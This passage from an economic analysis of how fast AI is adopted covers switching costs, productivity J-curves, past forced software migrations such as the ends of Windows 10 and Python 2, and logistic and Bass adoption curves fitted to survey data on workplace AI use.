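Suppose α is 0.2 and β is 0.15. The cost is 0.85 with no automation, 0.90 with half the work automated and 0.65 with all of it automated. Automating only the shared task therefore makes the firm worse off, even though the machine works perfectly. Partial automation can't lower the cost if β is greater than α/2. Full automation can, but the firm then has to buy and install machines for every task.

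A company that gives AI to its claims handlers without changing its approval forms, audit rules and customer letters could be in this position. Staff would find the old way quicker, go back to it, and appear in a usage report as unwilling. The same model could explain why Copilot reduced time spent on email but not time spent in meetings in Microsoft's trial, if β is small for email and large for meetings.

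Feigenbaum and Gross point out that hybrid seed corn, vaccines and antibiotics spread fast because farmers and doctors could use them without reorganising anything. They borrow a distinction between AI that fits into an existing task, such as fraud detection in card payments, and AI that is useful only within a redesigned system. A forecast should treat the two separately. AT&T is also an extreme case. It was a regulated monopoly with a physical network and no deadline, so its sixty years of installation are no guide to how fast office software will spread.

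### The J-curve and the other $1.70

When a firm reorganises for a new technology, its measured productivity usually falls before it rises. In the example, data work and training take 10,000 hours of staff time, which costs $400,000 at $40 an hour. The firm's staff work about 2 million hours a year, so if nobody saves time at first, the firm produces 0.5% less for the same payroll. When 400 people later save 2% of their time, it produces 0.8% more than before the switch. Plotted over time, its productivity roughly follows the shape of a J.

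Part of the dip is an accounting problem. Firms record a new machine as an investment but treat retraining and redesign as ordinary costs, although their benefits also last for years. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) summarises a 2021 study by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, which corrected for this and estimated that American productivity in 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figures showed.

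The dip also reflects real disruption, not only an accounting problem. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, used Census Bureau data on American factories in 2017 and 2021. Factories that adopted AI lost productivity at first, and also built up unfinished goods, bought robots and cut staff. Early adopters that survived this period later grew faster on average. Yu and colleagues found a similar J-shaped curve in the profit margins of S&P 500 firms as their use of AI deepened, but no link between AI use and revenue per employee. They don't claim that AI caused either pattern, and firms with healthy profits may have more to spend on AI.

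*The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 22.8% of factories used any AI in 2021, and that users tended to have cloud computing rather than older computer systems on their own premises. Adjusting is harder with older systems. McElheran told MIT Sloan that AI "isn't plug-and-play", particularly for established firms. The factory data predate chatbots, however, and a writing assistant needs less adjustment than a robot arm.

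Adapting an organisation to a new technology can cost more than the technology itself. Goldman Sachs estimated in July 2026 that businesses in the computer era needed to spend at least $1.70 on software, data systems and reorganisation for every dollar they invested in hardware, according to Lichtenberg. Elsie Peng, an economist at the bank, found that computers slightly reduced productivity in the first four years, produced a statistically significant gain only after eight, and had their largest effect in year 12. Spending on reorganisation did not rise sharply until the mid-1990s. The largest gains were in the industries that spent most on redesigning work, rather than in those that bought the most hardware.

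The $1.70 figure comes from computers and applies to hardware, so it may not hold for AI. In the 1,000-person firm, the one-off cost is about 1.7 times a year's licences. Applying the ratio to five years of licences instead would make the one-off cost $3.1 million, and payback at 40% use would take 11 years. Nobody has measured which basis is closer to the truth for AI, so the ratio is better used as a warning about one-off costs than as an input to a forecast.

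Two of the three causes Peng gives for the long wait also apply less to AI. In the 1980s, components were expensive, and many uses of computers had to wait until enough people were online. Firms can now rent AI by the month, and people are already online. The remaining cause, reorganisation, was the biggest. Goldman finds that spending on reorganisation is growing more slowly than it did in the computer era, while hardware investment is growing faster, although official statistics may miss some of the reorganisation. An Atlanta Fed survey implies about $280 billion of AI-related reorganisation spending in 2026.

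### Where organisations are stuck now

In *AI Deployment and Productivity*, Nomura and Tatsumi (2026) explain why a successful demonstration of AI often doesn't lead to deployment. The firm has to connect the system to various old software systems, satisfy its rules on security and data, and decide who approves the AI's work, who monitors it and how to handle unusual cases. They expect the cost to fall as firms learn from earlier projects. Tatsumi works for Accenture, which sells this kind of help, but the tasks they list match what happened at AT&T.

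Organisations spend much of the switch waiting for decisions. Suppose a security review takes three months and a firm sets its software budget once a year. If reviews finish at random times of year, requests then wait an average of six months for the next budget. The average delay is therefore nine months, even if the review involves only two weeks of work. At 40% use, that delay costs the 1,000-person firm $210,000. A firm halfway through a three-year contract with another supplier may wait longer. During the wait, the product can change enough that the reviewers have to start again.

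Liability adds a cost to each piece of work. Suppose AI saves an accountant an hour on a report, but the accounting firm is liable for errors and asks a partner to spend 40 minutes checking it. If the partner's time costs twice as much as the accountant's, the check costs as much as 80 minutes of the accountant's time, and the firm loses money by using AI. Better AI won't change this until the firm trusts the AI enough to check less, or until the firm's insurer and regulator allow less checking.

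One decision can stop a very large group from using AI. Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* reports that New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, announced bans on student use of generative AI in September 2026. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. The bans are closer to refusal than to inertia, because officials decided against AI. But they also bind students and teachers who would have chosen to use it, so a survey of attitudes would not predict them. A moratorium slows adoption, but only a permanent ban lowers the level it can eventually reach.

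### Can AI agents do the work themselves?

Unlike AT&T, organisations today could use AI to offset part of the cost of installing it. Agents can now write the code that connects two systems, convert old records, test for security flaws and draft the training guide. The saving depends on which costs agents can remove.

If agents do 80% of the data work in the 1,000-person firm and half of the security testing, but can't shorten the training or the contract talks, the one-off cost falls from $600,000 to $348,000. Payback falls from 2.1 years to 1.2 at 40% use, and from 15 years to 8.7 at 25% use, which is still too long. At 25% use, persuading another 150 people to use the assistant would shorten payback far more than cheaper integration would.

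Agents also need permission before they start. An agent that tidies up a firm's personnel records has to be able to read them, so the firm has to complete the security review before the agent can do the work that was meant to make the review easier. An agent can prepare the paperwork, but if the committee meets once a quarter, the firm still has to wait for the next meeting.

Microsoft's behaviour suggests that switching to AI still takes a lot of human work. Its Frontier division sends engineers to work with customers, and in October 2026 Nadella called business adoption of AI a "decadelong thing", according to Millward. Nadella was explaining to investors why he prefers many customers to a few huge ones, so he had a reason to sound patient. Wayne Roye, who runs a company that installs Microsoft's products, told Millward that he sees more value in systems he can sell repeatedly than in agents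 tailored to one organisation. If other installers agree, firms with unusual procedures will wait longest, as they did with mainframes.

The reply is much stronger for agents that do whole jobs. If an agent handles invoices from arrival to payment, the firm no longer needs 400 people to change their habits, and the share of staff who use AI no longer matters. In Feigenbaum and Gross's terms, the firm goes straight to full automation and keeps the benefit of having every task done the same way, while agents reduce the cost of converting each task. New firms also have no old system to keep running. Bresnahan and Greenstein found a similar advantage in the 1990s, when new sites chose networked computers more readily than established ones.

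A forecast should therefore assume that the technical part of the switching cost will fall quickly, and that the time needed for approvals, contracts and trust will fall much more slowly. Cheaper integration will shorten the delay by months for assistants that depend on each employee's cooperation. It could shorten the delay by years for agents that replace a whole process, but only after someone with the authority has agreed to let them run it.

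## Using past forced software migrations as a guide

Software companies and governments have often tried to move large numbers of people to a new system, and the results show how long users resist when pushed. Forecasters call a set of comparable past cases a *reference class*. They use it to make a starting estimate, then adjust for how the new case differs.

The reference class has eight cases. Two are the ends of support for Windows XP and Windows 10. Three more are the change from version 2 to version 3 of the Python programming language, the move from SAP's older business suite, which runs the accounts and supply chains of many large firms, to its successor S/4HANA, and the adoption of electronic records by American hospitals after the HITECH Act of 2009. The sixth is IPv6, the newer addressing system for the internet and the only long migration for which nobody set a deadline. The last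 two cases failed: the English health service's National Programme for IT, and the start screen that replaced the Start menu in Windows 8. Including only migrations that went ahead would make delays look too short.

In the table, the clock starts when the replacement came out or, for hospitals, when Congress passed the act.

| Migration | Announced | Deadline | Extensions | Moved at the deadline | Years to 50% / 90% | What forced the move | What had not moved |
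|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows XP to a later Windows | 2007 | April 2014 | Paid updates for large customers | 72% | 4½ / 9 | End of security updates | 0.3% of PCs in early 2025 |
| Windows 10 to 11 | 2015 | October 2025 | To October 2027 for homes, October 2028 for paying firms | 50 to 60% | 4 / not yet | End of free security updates | 17 to 30% of PCs in mid-2026 |
| Python 2 to 3 | 2008 | 2015, then January 2020 | Five years | 90% | About 8 / 11 | Libraries dropped Python 2 | 6% of programmers in 2020 |
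| SAP's older suite to S/4HANA | 2015 | End of 2025, then end of 2027 | Two years, then paid support to 2030 | Not yet due | Over 10 / not yet | End of SAP's maintenance | 61% had not bought it by the end of 2024 |
| US hospitals to electronic records | 2009 | Penalties from October 2014 | One stage of the rules slipped a year | 76% | 4 / over 6 | Subsidy, then penalties | 16% of hospitals in 2015 |
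| IPv4 to IPv6 | 1995 | None | None | No deadline | About 30 / not yet | Shortage of addresses | About half of Google's users in 2025 |
| English health service's national programme | 2002 | 2010 | Slipped by about five years | Few hospitals | Never | Central contracts | Most detailed care records |
| Windows 7 to the Windows 8 start screen | 2011 | None | None | No deadline | Never | Removal of the Start menu | Over four-fifths of PCs |

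The Windows percentages count PCs, the Python ones count programmers who answered a survey, and the SAP ones count customers who had bought a licence. Gartner, a research firm, estimated that 39% of the older suite's customers had bought S/4HANA by the end of 2024. Some of them had not begun to install it, so the share running it must have been lower, and the table overstates how far SAP's migration had progressed.

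### Before and after the Windows 10 deadline

Windows 11 came out in October 2021 as a free upgrade for PCs that met its hardware requirements. Two years later, StatCounter, which estimates market shares from website visits, found it on 23.6% of Windows PCs (HotHardware, *Windows 11 Is Getting Crushed By Windows 10 In This Stat*). The share was 35.6% after three years (Tom's Hardware, *Windows 11 gains momentum with over 35% market share*) and 49.0% at the end of August 2025, six weeks before Microsoft ended free support for Windows 10 (Knight 2025, *Nearly half of all desktop PCs now run Windows 11*).

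Windows 10 spread faster than Windows 11. It was free for owners of Windows 7 and 8, as Fortune (2015) noted at its launch. Two and a half years later, in January 2018, it had a 42.8% share, according to StatCounter figures reported in Gadgets 360's *Windows 10 Finally More Popular Than Windows 7 Worldwide*. Windows 11 had 26.7% at almost the same point after its own launch.

Hardware probably explains a good part of why firms adopted Windows 11 more slowly than Windows 10, since Microsoft does not support Windows 11 on many PCs that ran Windows 10 well. Windows 11 also gave firms little reason to hurry. Price can't explain the gap, because both upgrades were free. TechRadar's *Windows 11 still can't topple its older sibling* reports that Dell's executives put Windows 11 adoption more than ten percentage points behind earlier upgrade cycles at a similar stage.

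Many users moved only after the deadline had passed. *Windows 10 Holdouts Carry Three Times the Risk of Windows 11* (Libeer, 2026) uses customer data from Lansweeper, which makes software that lists the devices on a firm's network. It reports that Windows 10 fell from about 50% of these customers' Windows machines in mid-2025 to the low-to-mid 40s when support ended in October, about 18.6% in June 2026 and 16.9% in July. Windows 10 therefore lost fewer than ten points in the last months before the deadline and about 25 in the nine months after it. It lost about three points a month between October and June, and was still losing 1.7 a month if the last two figures are a month apart, although Libeer describes the migration as having slowed to a crawl.

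Lansweeper's figures differ slightly. *Windows 10 vs 11 Deployments in the Workplace* (Dochy, 2025) put Windows 11 at 60.1% in September 2025, a month before the deadline, which leaves less than 40% for Windows 10. SecurityWeek (2025) put the share still on Windows 10 at more than 40% on the day of the deadline. The table therefore gives a range of 50 to 60% for the share that had moved.

The figures since then are even harder to reconcile. According to TechRadar's *Has the death of Windows 10 finally begun?* (2026), StatCounter's share for Windows 11 rose from 50.7% at the end of December 2025 to 62.4% in January, and gained 22 points in total over two months. People did not replace or upgrade a fifth of the world's Windows PCs that quickly, so much of the jump must come from how StatCounter measures share. By July the share had fallen to 68.9%, down almost a point in a month, according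 to IT之家's *2026 年 7 月全球桌面 Windows 份额* (2026). Le Comptoir du Hardware's *Windows 11 a 5 ans* (2026) put it just above 70% in October, five years after the launch.

Hales (2026), in *Windows 11 surpasses 70% among PC gamers on Steam*, reports a similar share from a survey by the games platform Steam. HP, the computer maker, told investors in May 2026 that roughly 30% of its installed base was still on Windows 10, according to Windows Latest (2026). HP sells to households as well as firms, while Lansweeper's customers care enough about their machines to pay for an inventory, so the true Windows 10 share in mid-2026 probably lay between 17% and 30%. A forecaster who treated StatCounter's December figure as final would have missed most of the deadline's effect, and one who extrapolated from January and February would have expected Windows 10 to vanish by the summer.

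### Whether people believed the deadline

Microsoft did not change the official end-of-support date for Windows 10, but it softened the consequences several times. At first, home users could get one more year of security updates, until October 2026, by paying $30, redeeming loyalty points or backing up their settings to Microsoft's cloud. In the European Economic Area they only had to sign in with a Microsoft account, as Licensing School's *Windows 10 ESUs for consumers* explains. On 25 June 2026 Microsoft added a second year.

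Microsoft announced a second year of free Windows 10 security updates in an editor's note at the foot of a year-old blog post, *Stay secure with Windows 11, Copilot+ PCs and Windows 365* (2025). Bissett (2026), in *Microsoft Moved the Windows 10 Deadline in a Footnote*, admits that four pages of his own site, which tracks such dates, still gave the old deadline for 76 days afterwards. James (2026), in *Microsoft extends free Windows 10 security updates for a second year*, notes that the extension came as a memory shortage was raising PC prices. The shortage may be a good reason for the extension, but the extra year also rewarded people who had ignored the first deadline.

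Microsoft had already given way on Office. In May 2025 it postponed the end of security updates for the Microsoft 365 apps on Windows 10 from October 2025 to October 2028 (Foley, 2025, *Microsoft to provide security updates for M365 apps on Windows 10*). Directions on Microsoft (2025) recalled that Microsoft had allowed the same three extra years on Windows 7. Customers who remembered that could reasonably have planned on another extension.

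In a Windows Central poll after the June extension, 68% of the readers who responded said they would stay on Windows 10 through 2027 (Okemwa, 2026, *Microsoft keeps Windows 10 alive longer*). People who read about Windows for pleasure are a poor sample of PC owners, but the poll does suggest that the second extension led some people to think they could keep waiting.

SAP made its deadline less credible by postponing it. It had told customers that maintenance of the older suite would end in 2025. In February 2020, with most of them still using it, SAP moved the date to the end of 2027 and offered maintenance until the end of 2030 for an extra two percentage points on the annual fee. For a customer paying 22% of the licence price each year, that raises the fee by about 9%. A large firm would hardly notice the increase next to a migration that takes years and disrupts its accounts.

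Python's maintainers also gave way, but only once. In 2014 they moved the end of Python 2 maintenance from 2015 to 2020, then kept to the new date, as they had told everyone well in advance they would. In a survey run by the Python Software Foundation and the software company JetBrains, 75% of respondents mainly used Python 3 in 2017, and 90% did at the end of 2019. People who answer a survey about Python are more engaged than most Python users, so the shares among all users were probably lower, but the trend is hard to doubt.

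The cases suggest that a first extension delays migration by a few years, and that users watch what happens next. Extensions can also be sensible. For example, a hospital is right to postpone a records system that isn't safe yet, even though a forecaster will see it as delay.

### What staying put costs

Users who miss a Windows deadline stop getting security updates. In July 2026 Lansweeper counted an average of 1,903 known vulnerabilities on a Windows 10 device and 652 on a Windows 11 device. Lansweeper sells tools for finding such devices, so it gains from an alarming number, but Windows 10 devices clearly have more vulnerabilities. In September 2026 Microsoft fixed 966 flaws in one monthly update, its largest to date, and Bissett notes that a Windows 10 PC outside the extended programme received none of the fixes.

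Most home users never feel that threat, but firms do because insurers now routinely ask whether they run unsupported software and can refuse a claim if they do. The security rules for card payments also require supported systems. Large firms face more of this pressure than small ones, which fits Libeer's finding that Windows 10 was on 16.6% of machines at large enterprises and 21.4% at small and medium-sized firms. About two-thirds of enterprises had finished migrating by the deadline, according to the research firm Omdia, while small firms will still be migrating well into 2027, as Computer Weekly's *A fifth of PC devices still on Windows 10* (2026) reports.

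For firms, Microsoft also put a price on delay. Updates cost $61 per device in the first year after the deadline. Windows Forum's *Windows 10 ESU Year 2* (2026) gives $122 for the second, and $183 for a firm that joins only then, because it has to pay for the first year too. If the price doubles once more, three years come to $427 per device:

$61 + $122 + $244 = $427

An organisation with 1,000 PCs would pay $427,000 to wait three years, and would then still have to buy new PCs, which would cost $800,000 at $800 each. Waiting one year costs only $61,000, little enough that a busy IT department might choose it without much thought. The price rises so steeply that waiting much longer makes little sense, and most firms seem to have avoided it.

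Only 2.8% of the remaining Windows 10 devices in Lansweeper's data fail the hardware requirements for Windows 11, which is about half a percent of all the Windows machines it sees. Healthcare has one of the highest shares of Windows 10, at 23.0%, yet only 1.1% of those devices can't run Windows 11. The reason is that changing the operating system on a certified medical device can mean having a regulator approve the device again, a Lansweeper specialist told Computer Weekly. He also said that small firms often need new hardware to migrate, which seems at odds with the 2.8% figure. Perhaps many of their PCs could run Windows 11 but are too old to be worth upgrading. Almost nobody in these organisations is staying on Windows 10 because they object to Windows 11, so they are a good example of institutional inertia.

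Subsidies can move organisations faster than threats. The HITECH Act offered American hospitals extra payments from 2011 if they used certified electronic records, and cut their Medicare payments from October 2014 if they did not. The share of hospitals with at least a basic electronic records system rose from 9% in 2008 to 76% in 2014 and 84% in 2015, according to the federal office that coordinates health IT.

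Some of that would have happened anyway, and a comparison group shows how much. Adler-Milstein and Jha (2017), in *HITECH Act Drove Large Gains in Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption*, compared hospitals that qualified for the money with others, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals, that did not. Among those that qualified, adoption had been rising by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments and rose by 14.2 points a year afterwards. Among the rest, the rise went from 0.1 points a year to 3.3. Subtracting one change from the other leaves the effect of the money:

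(14.2 − 3.2) − (3.3 − 0.1) = 7.8 points a year

If the two groups would otherwise have followed similar paths, more than half of the growth therefore came from the incentives. That assumption is doubtful because psychiatric hospitals have different needs from general ones.

England pursued the same goal and failed. In 2002 the government began the National Programme for IT, which was supposed to give every patient an electronic care record by 2010. Ministers signed contracts with a few large suppliers, each responsible for a region, so hospitals had little say over which systems they got. Two of the suppliers left. By 2011 the programme had spent £2.7 billion on detailed care records systems, and the National Audit Office, the government's auditor, judged this poor value. That September the government announced it would dismantle the programme.

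Money alone does not explain the difference between the two countries. American hospitals chose their own systems and were paid for using them, while English hospitals waited for systems that somebody else had bought. The English programme did succeed in one area, giving every acute hospital trust digital storage for X-rays and scans by the end of 2007. This suited radiologists' existing work better than film did, whereas the care record required every doctor and nurse to change how they wrote things down.

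### Compatibility and the old way

Python 3 was a better language that could not run much of the code written for Python 2. A programmer could not move a project until every library it used, meaning the ready-made code it depended on, had moved as well. Suppose a project uses 20 libraries, and each has independently a 90% chance of working with Python 3. The chance that all of them do is:

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

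If the chance for each library rises to 99%, the chance that all of a project's libraries are ready rises to 82%. Library authors could therefore spend years converting most of their code while most projects stayed stuck, and then projects could move very quickly. Some programmers did hate Python 3, but most were waiting for other people to convert their libraries. A forecaster who saw only the early years would have mistaken that wait for hatred of Python 3.

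The same dependence later pushed people to leave Python 2. Django, a popular toolkit for building websites, dropped Python 2 in its December 2017 release, and NumPy, which much scientific software depends on, stopped adding features for it at the start of 2019. After that, staying on Python 2 meant giving up improvements to the tools people used every day. Losing library support probably did more to make people switch than losing the maintainers' security fixes, since companies could pay a vendor to keep patching the old version, and some did.

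IPv6 never reached that point. Engineers published it in 1995 because the older system, IPv4, had too few addresses for the internet they expected. The organisation that allocates addresses handed out its last large blocks of IPv4 addresses in February 2011, but the internet kept working because a household or company could put many devices behind a single address. An operator that adopts IPv6 still has to run IPv4, since many sites use nothing else, so it pays for both and gains little until others have moved. Fewer than 1% of Google's users connected over IPv6 in mid-2012, and a little under half did in 2025. The operators of the internet's predecessor changed its main protocol on 1 January 1983, when the network was small enough for them to turn off the old one.

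With Windows 8, Microsoft tried to change users' habits by removing the interface they were used to. Released in October 2012, it opened on a screen of large tiles designed for touch, and its desktop had no Start button. Users could avoid these changes by staying on Windows 7, which Microsoft supported until 2020, or by installing one of several small programs that restored the Start menu. Microsoft brought back a Start button in 2013 with Windows 8.1 and a proper Start menu with Windows 10. According to NetMarketShare, another web analytics firm, Windows 8 and 8.1 together never reached a fifth of desktop PCs. Microsoft undid the design itself in under three years, whereas its reversals over Copilot buttons in 2026 left the assistant in place.

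Windows XP shows what happens when people can keep using the old software but it gets worse. When support ended in April 2014, NetMarketShare still found XP on almost 28% of desktop PCs. The British government paid about £5.5 million for another year of updates for the public sector. In May 2017, Microsoft released a free XP patch during the WannaCry ransomware attack. Eleven years after support ended, XP was still on 0.27% of Windows PCs and Windows 7 on 2.24%, according to Neowin's *Windows 11 reaches new all-time high market share*. Forecasters should expect a few users to hold out for many years, but these users matter only if the outcome being forecast requires everyone to switch.

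### Where bundled AI differs

In all the Windows migrations, the slow part was getting the new software onto the machines. By contrast, a vendor can add a bundled assistant from its own servers overnight, and the user doesn't need a new PC or a technician. Windows 11 took five years to reach 70% of Windows PCs, while Google's AI Overviews took about two to reach 2.5 billion monthly users. A forecast that applied the Windows 11 curve to the supply of AI would greatly underestimate how quickly it becomes available.

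A bundle puts little pressure on people to use the AI, because it usually takes nothing away from those who don't use it. Someone who ignores Copilot in Word keeps Word, with full support and security updates, and insurers don't ask whether staff have tried the assistant. In Microsoft's trial, weekly use among licence holders settled at about 37%. A Windows XP user in 2014 had a growing reason to move, but a Word user's only reasons to use Copilot in 2026 are its quality and perhaps a manager's usage target.

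Microsoft charges firms more each year for staying on Windows 10, but it charges home subscribers less for staying on a Classic plan without the AI assistant. Even if it withdrew the Classic plans, subscribers would have to pay for the assistant but wouldn't have to use it.

A few bundles do remove the old way of using a product, as American schools found with Google Search. These cases resemble Windows 8 more than Windows 10, because the vendor changed how a familiar product works and people can switch to another. If vendors begin to replace menus and search boxes with an assistant, so that people must ask for what they used to click on, the Windows 8 case will become much more relevant.

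AI also improves quickly, which should make it spread faster than the software in the historical cases did. A user who gave up on an assistant in 2024 would find a far better one now, while a user who disliked Windows 11 in 2022 had much the same reasons to dislike it in 2025. The only similar improvement in the historical cases was the growth in the number of Python libraries.

Compatibility remains an obstacle once an organisation wants to rely on AI. An employee can use an assistant alone, but an automated process may pass through ten departments, each of which must agree to let an agent read its files and act on them. If each independently has a 90% chance of agreeing within a year, the chance that all ten do is 35%. The records systems and SAP's suite are the best guides to this stage, because their software was also ready long before the organisations were. Electrification and telephone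 exchanges took even longer, for similar reasons.

### Weighting the cases

A simple way to get one number from the class is to record how long each migration took to move half of its users and take the median, or middle value. The median suits this class better than the average because it depends only on the order of the cases, so we can rank a migration that never happened last without inventing a number of years for it.

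From shortest to longest, the eight values are 4 years for the hospitals, 4 for Windows 11, 4½ for leaving XP, about 8 for Python, more than 10 for SAP, about 30 for IPv6, and never for the two failures. The Python figure is a guess based on the 75% it had reached in its ninth year. The median falls between Python and SAP, so the estimate is about nine years or more.

Weighting the cases equally treats an operating system upgrade as being as informative as a change in how doctors work. The slow part of bundled AI is getting people to work differently, so the cases in which people had to do that deserve more weight. If those five (the hospitals, Python, SAP, the English programme and Windows 8) count double, the total weight is 13. Counting from the fastest case, the cumulative weight is 2 after the hospitals, 3 after Windows 11, 4 after XP and 6 after Python. It passes the halfway mark of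 6½ at SAP, which raises the estimate to more than ten years.

The table repeats both calculations with cases left out.

| Cases left out | Equal weights | Double weight where work changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 years or more | Over 10 years |
| US hospitals | Over 10 years | Over 10 years |
| Python | Over 10 years | Over 10 years |
| SAP | 8 years | 8 years |
| IPv6 | 8 years | 9 years or more |
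| One of the failures | 8 years | 8 years |
| Both failures | 6 years | 8 years |

Leaving out any single case moves the estimate by only a couple of years in most rows, but this is a little misleading because "over 10" has no upper limit. The failed migrations affect the estimate most. With equal weights, leaving out both would shorten it by about three years, or a third. There must also be failed migrations that nobody remembers well enough to include, and adding a third would push the equal-weights estimate past ten years.

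The doubling is arbitrary. A forecaster who thought the supplier's control over the software mattered most would give the Windows cases more weight and get a figure closer to four years. Forecasters should write down their weights before calculating, because it is easy to find reasons afterwards for whatever answer seems right.

Data on AI use deserve far more weight than the estimates from past migrations in predicting how fast that use will grow. In November 2025, three years after the release of ChatGPT, 35% of American workers used generative AI for work in a given week. Windows 11 was on 35.6% of Windows PCs three years after its release, helped by a published deadline and a free upgrade. Weekly use of AI has therefore kept pace with one of the fastest past migrations without anybody being forced, and it will probably pass half of workers long before nine years are up.

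There is less direct evidence about reliance, so past migrations are a more useful guide to it. Only the hospitals, SAP and the English programme required whole organisations to rebuild their work around new software. Half of the hospitals did so in four years, supported by more than $30 billion in public money for hospitals and doctors. Fewer than half of SAP's customers had done so after ten years, and England abandoned its programme after nine.

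## Turning resistance into an adoption curve

A forecast needs refusal, switching costs and institutional inertia in a common unit, the number of years by which they postpone a given level of use. An adoption curve does the conversion. Most forecasters start with the logistic curve, which is S-shaped:

A(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

A(t) is the share of people who have adopted at time t, in years. K is the adoption ceiling, r is the adoption speed, and t0 is the time when adoption reaches half of its ceiling. exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

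The curve is S-shaped because people mostly take up a technology after seeing others use it. Adoption starts slowly because there are few users to copy, is fastest at t0, and slows again when few non-users are left. Early on, the number of users multiplies by e^r each year, which is 2.7 if r is 1 and 1.65 if r is 0.5.

Rearranging the formula shows that the ratio of adopters to potential adopters still to come, A/(K − A), grows by the same factor every year. The time T to get from a share a to a share b is therefore:

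T = [ln(b/(K − b)) − ln(a/(K − a))] / r

Suppose 7% of people use an assistant, which is about the share of Microsoft's business users who had a paid Copilot seat in July 2026, and the target is 50%. With K = 0.9 and r = 1, the calculation is:

ln(0.5/0.4) − ln(0.07/0.83) = 0.22 + 2.47 ≈ 2.7 years

| Ceiling K | Speed r | Years from 7% to 50% | Years from 7% to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
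| 0.85 | 1 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 0.74 | 1 | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 3.6 | Never |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 5.4 | 7.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 7.3 | Never |
| 0.45 | 1 | Never | Never |

Lowering the ceiling from 0.9 to 0.6 means another 30% of people never use the assistant. That is far more refusal than the consumer surveys suggest, yet it delays the 50% mark by less than a year, while halving the speed delays it by nearly three years. Moderate refusal has little effect in the early years because adoption is still far below the ceiling.

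Refusal matters much more when the ceiling is close to the target. At r = 1, adoption reaches the target in 4.2 years with a ceiling of 0.55 and in 5.8 years with a ceiling of 0.51, but never reaches it with a ceiling of 0.45. A forecaster needs only a rough value of K to estimate when half of workers will use AI, but a more precise one to estimate when 70% will.

### People who start without being persuaded

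The logistic curve has no way to begin, since with no users there is nobody to copy. Frank Bass, who studied the sales of new consumer products, solved this in 1969 by adding people who adopt on their own. In the Bass model, the share of people who adopt per year is:

dA/dt = (p + qA/K)(K − A)

K − A is the share who could still adopt. Each year a fraction p of them adopt without influence from other users, and q measures how strongly existing users influence others to adopt. If p is zero, the model is the logistic curve with r equal to q.

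The extra term, p, suits bundled AI because a default-on feature reaches people who would never have looked for it. With K = 0.9 and q = 1, adoption takes 2.2 years to rise from 7% to 50% if p = 0.05, and 2.7 years if p = 0. If protests persuaded the vendor to ship the feature switched off, and p fell to zero, the delay would therefore be half a year. In this model, permanent refusal lowers K, hidden or disabled features lower p, and slow approvals and sceptical colleagues lower q.

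Neither formula accounts for people who stop using the product. A forecaster who fitted a curve to the number of people who had tried Copilot in Microsoft's trial would get a ceiling near 90%, but weekly use settled at about 37%.

### How fast AI is spreading

The best American series comes from the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who began asking people aged 18 to 64 about generative AI in August 2024. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), they found that 27% of workers used it for work in a given week in late 2024 and 10% used it every workday. In *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (2025), they put overall use, at work or at home, at 54.6% of adults, ten points higher than a year before. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which publishes their latest results, gives 60.8% for August 2026.

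*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) cites Gallup polls in which the share of American employees using AI at work doubled from 20% to 40% between 2023 and 2025. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) tracks the share of adults who have ever used ChatGPT. The table converts each series into an adoption speed, assuming a ceiling of 0.9. The November 2025 figures for weekly and daily use come from Allen.

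| What the figure counts | Period | Change | r if K = 0.9 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees who use AI at work | 2023 to 2025 | 20% to 40% | 0.5 | Appel and colleagues |
| Adults who have ever used ChatGPT | 2024 to 2026 | 23% to 44% | 0.5 | Pew Research Center |
| Adults who use generative AI for anything | August 2024 to August 2025 | 44.6% to 54.6% | 0.45 | Bick and colleagues |
| The same | August 2025 to August 2026 | 54.6% to 60.8% | 0.3 | Harvard University |
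| Workers who use it for work weekly | Late 2024 to November 2025 | 27% to 35% | 0.4 | Bick and colleagues, Allen |
| Workers who use it for work daily | Late 2024 to November 2025 | 10% to 12% | 0.2 | Bick and colleagues, Allen |

An r of 0.3 to 0.5 is reasonable for ordinary use. At 0.4, weekly use for work would rise from 35% to 50% in 1.7 years, by the middle of 2027. Gallup's later polls support an r in the upper part of the range. Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026) reports that 50% of employees used AI at work in February 2026, up from 21% in mid-2023, which again gives an r of about 0.5. Only 28% used it daily or a few times a week, so the 50% includes many people who use it rarely.

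Daily use, the closest measure of reliance in these surveys, is growing about half as fast as weekly use. At r = 0.2, it would take about ten years to go from 12% to 50%, which is close to the estimate based on past migrations for changes in how people work. But this calculation rests on a two-point rise between rounded figures, so r could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3, and the time could be anywhere from about seven to twenty years. The figures also predate the AI agents of 2026, which can take over longer pieces of work.

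The curve counts the people who use AI, regardless of how much they use it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that more than two-thirds used AI regularly, for an average of 1.5 hours a week. An executive whose use rises from ten minutes a week to ten hours does not change A(t).

### Comparisons with older technologies

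Earlier technologies spread more slowly. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Comin and Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and estimated that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention, with shorter lags for newer technologies. The 45 years can't be turned into an r, because they measure how long a technology took to arrive in a country, not how quickly it then spread among the people there. For bundled AI, which a vendor can supply to most of the world at once, the spread after arrival matters far more.

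Appel and colleagues report that electricity took more than 30 years to reach American farm households after the cities had it. They also report that personal computers took about 20 years from the first mass-market model in 1981 to reach most homes, and that the internet took about five years to reach the level of adoption that AI reached in two. *Americans have embraced AI quicker than television and cell phones*, by the polling firm Verasight, reports that 64% of American adults had used AI in the past month at the turn of 2026. Verasight estimates that this is about twice the pace of television in the 1950s and four times that of mobile phones in the 1990s.

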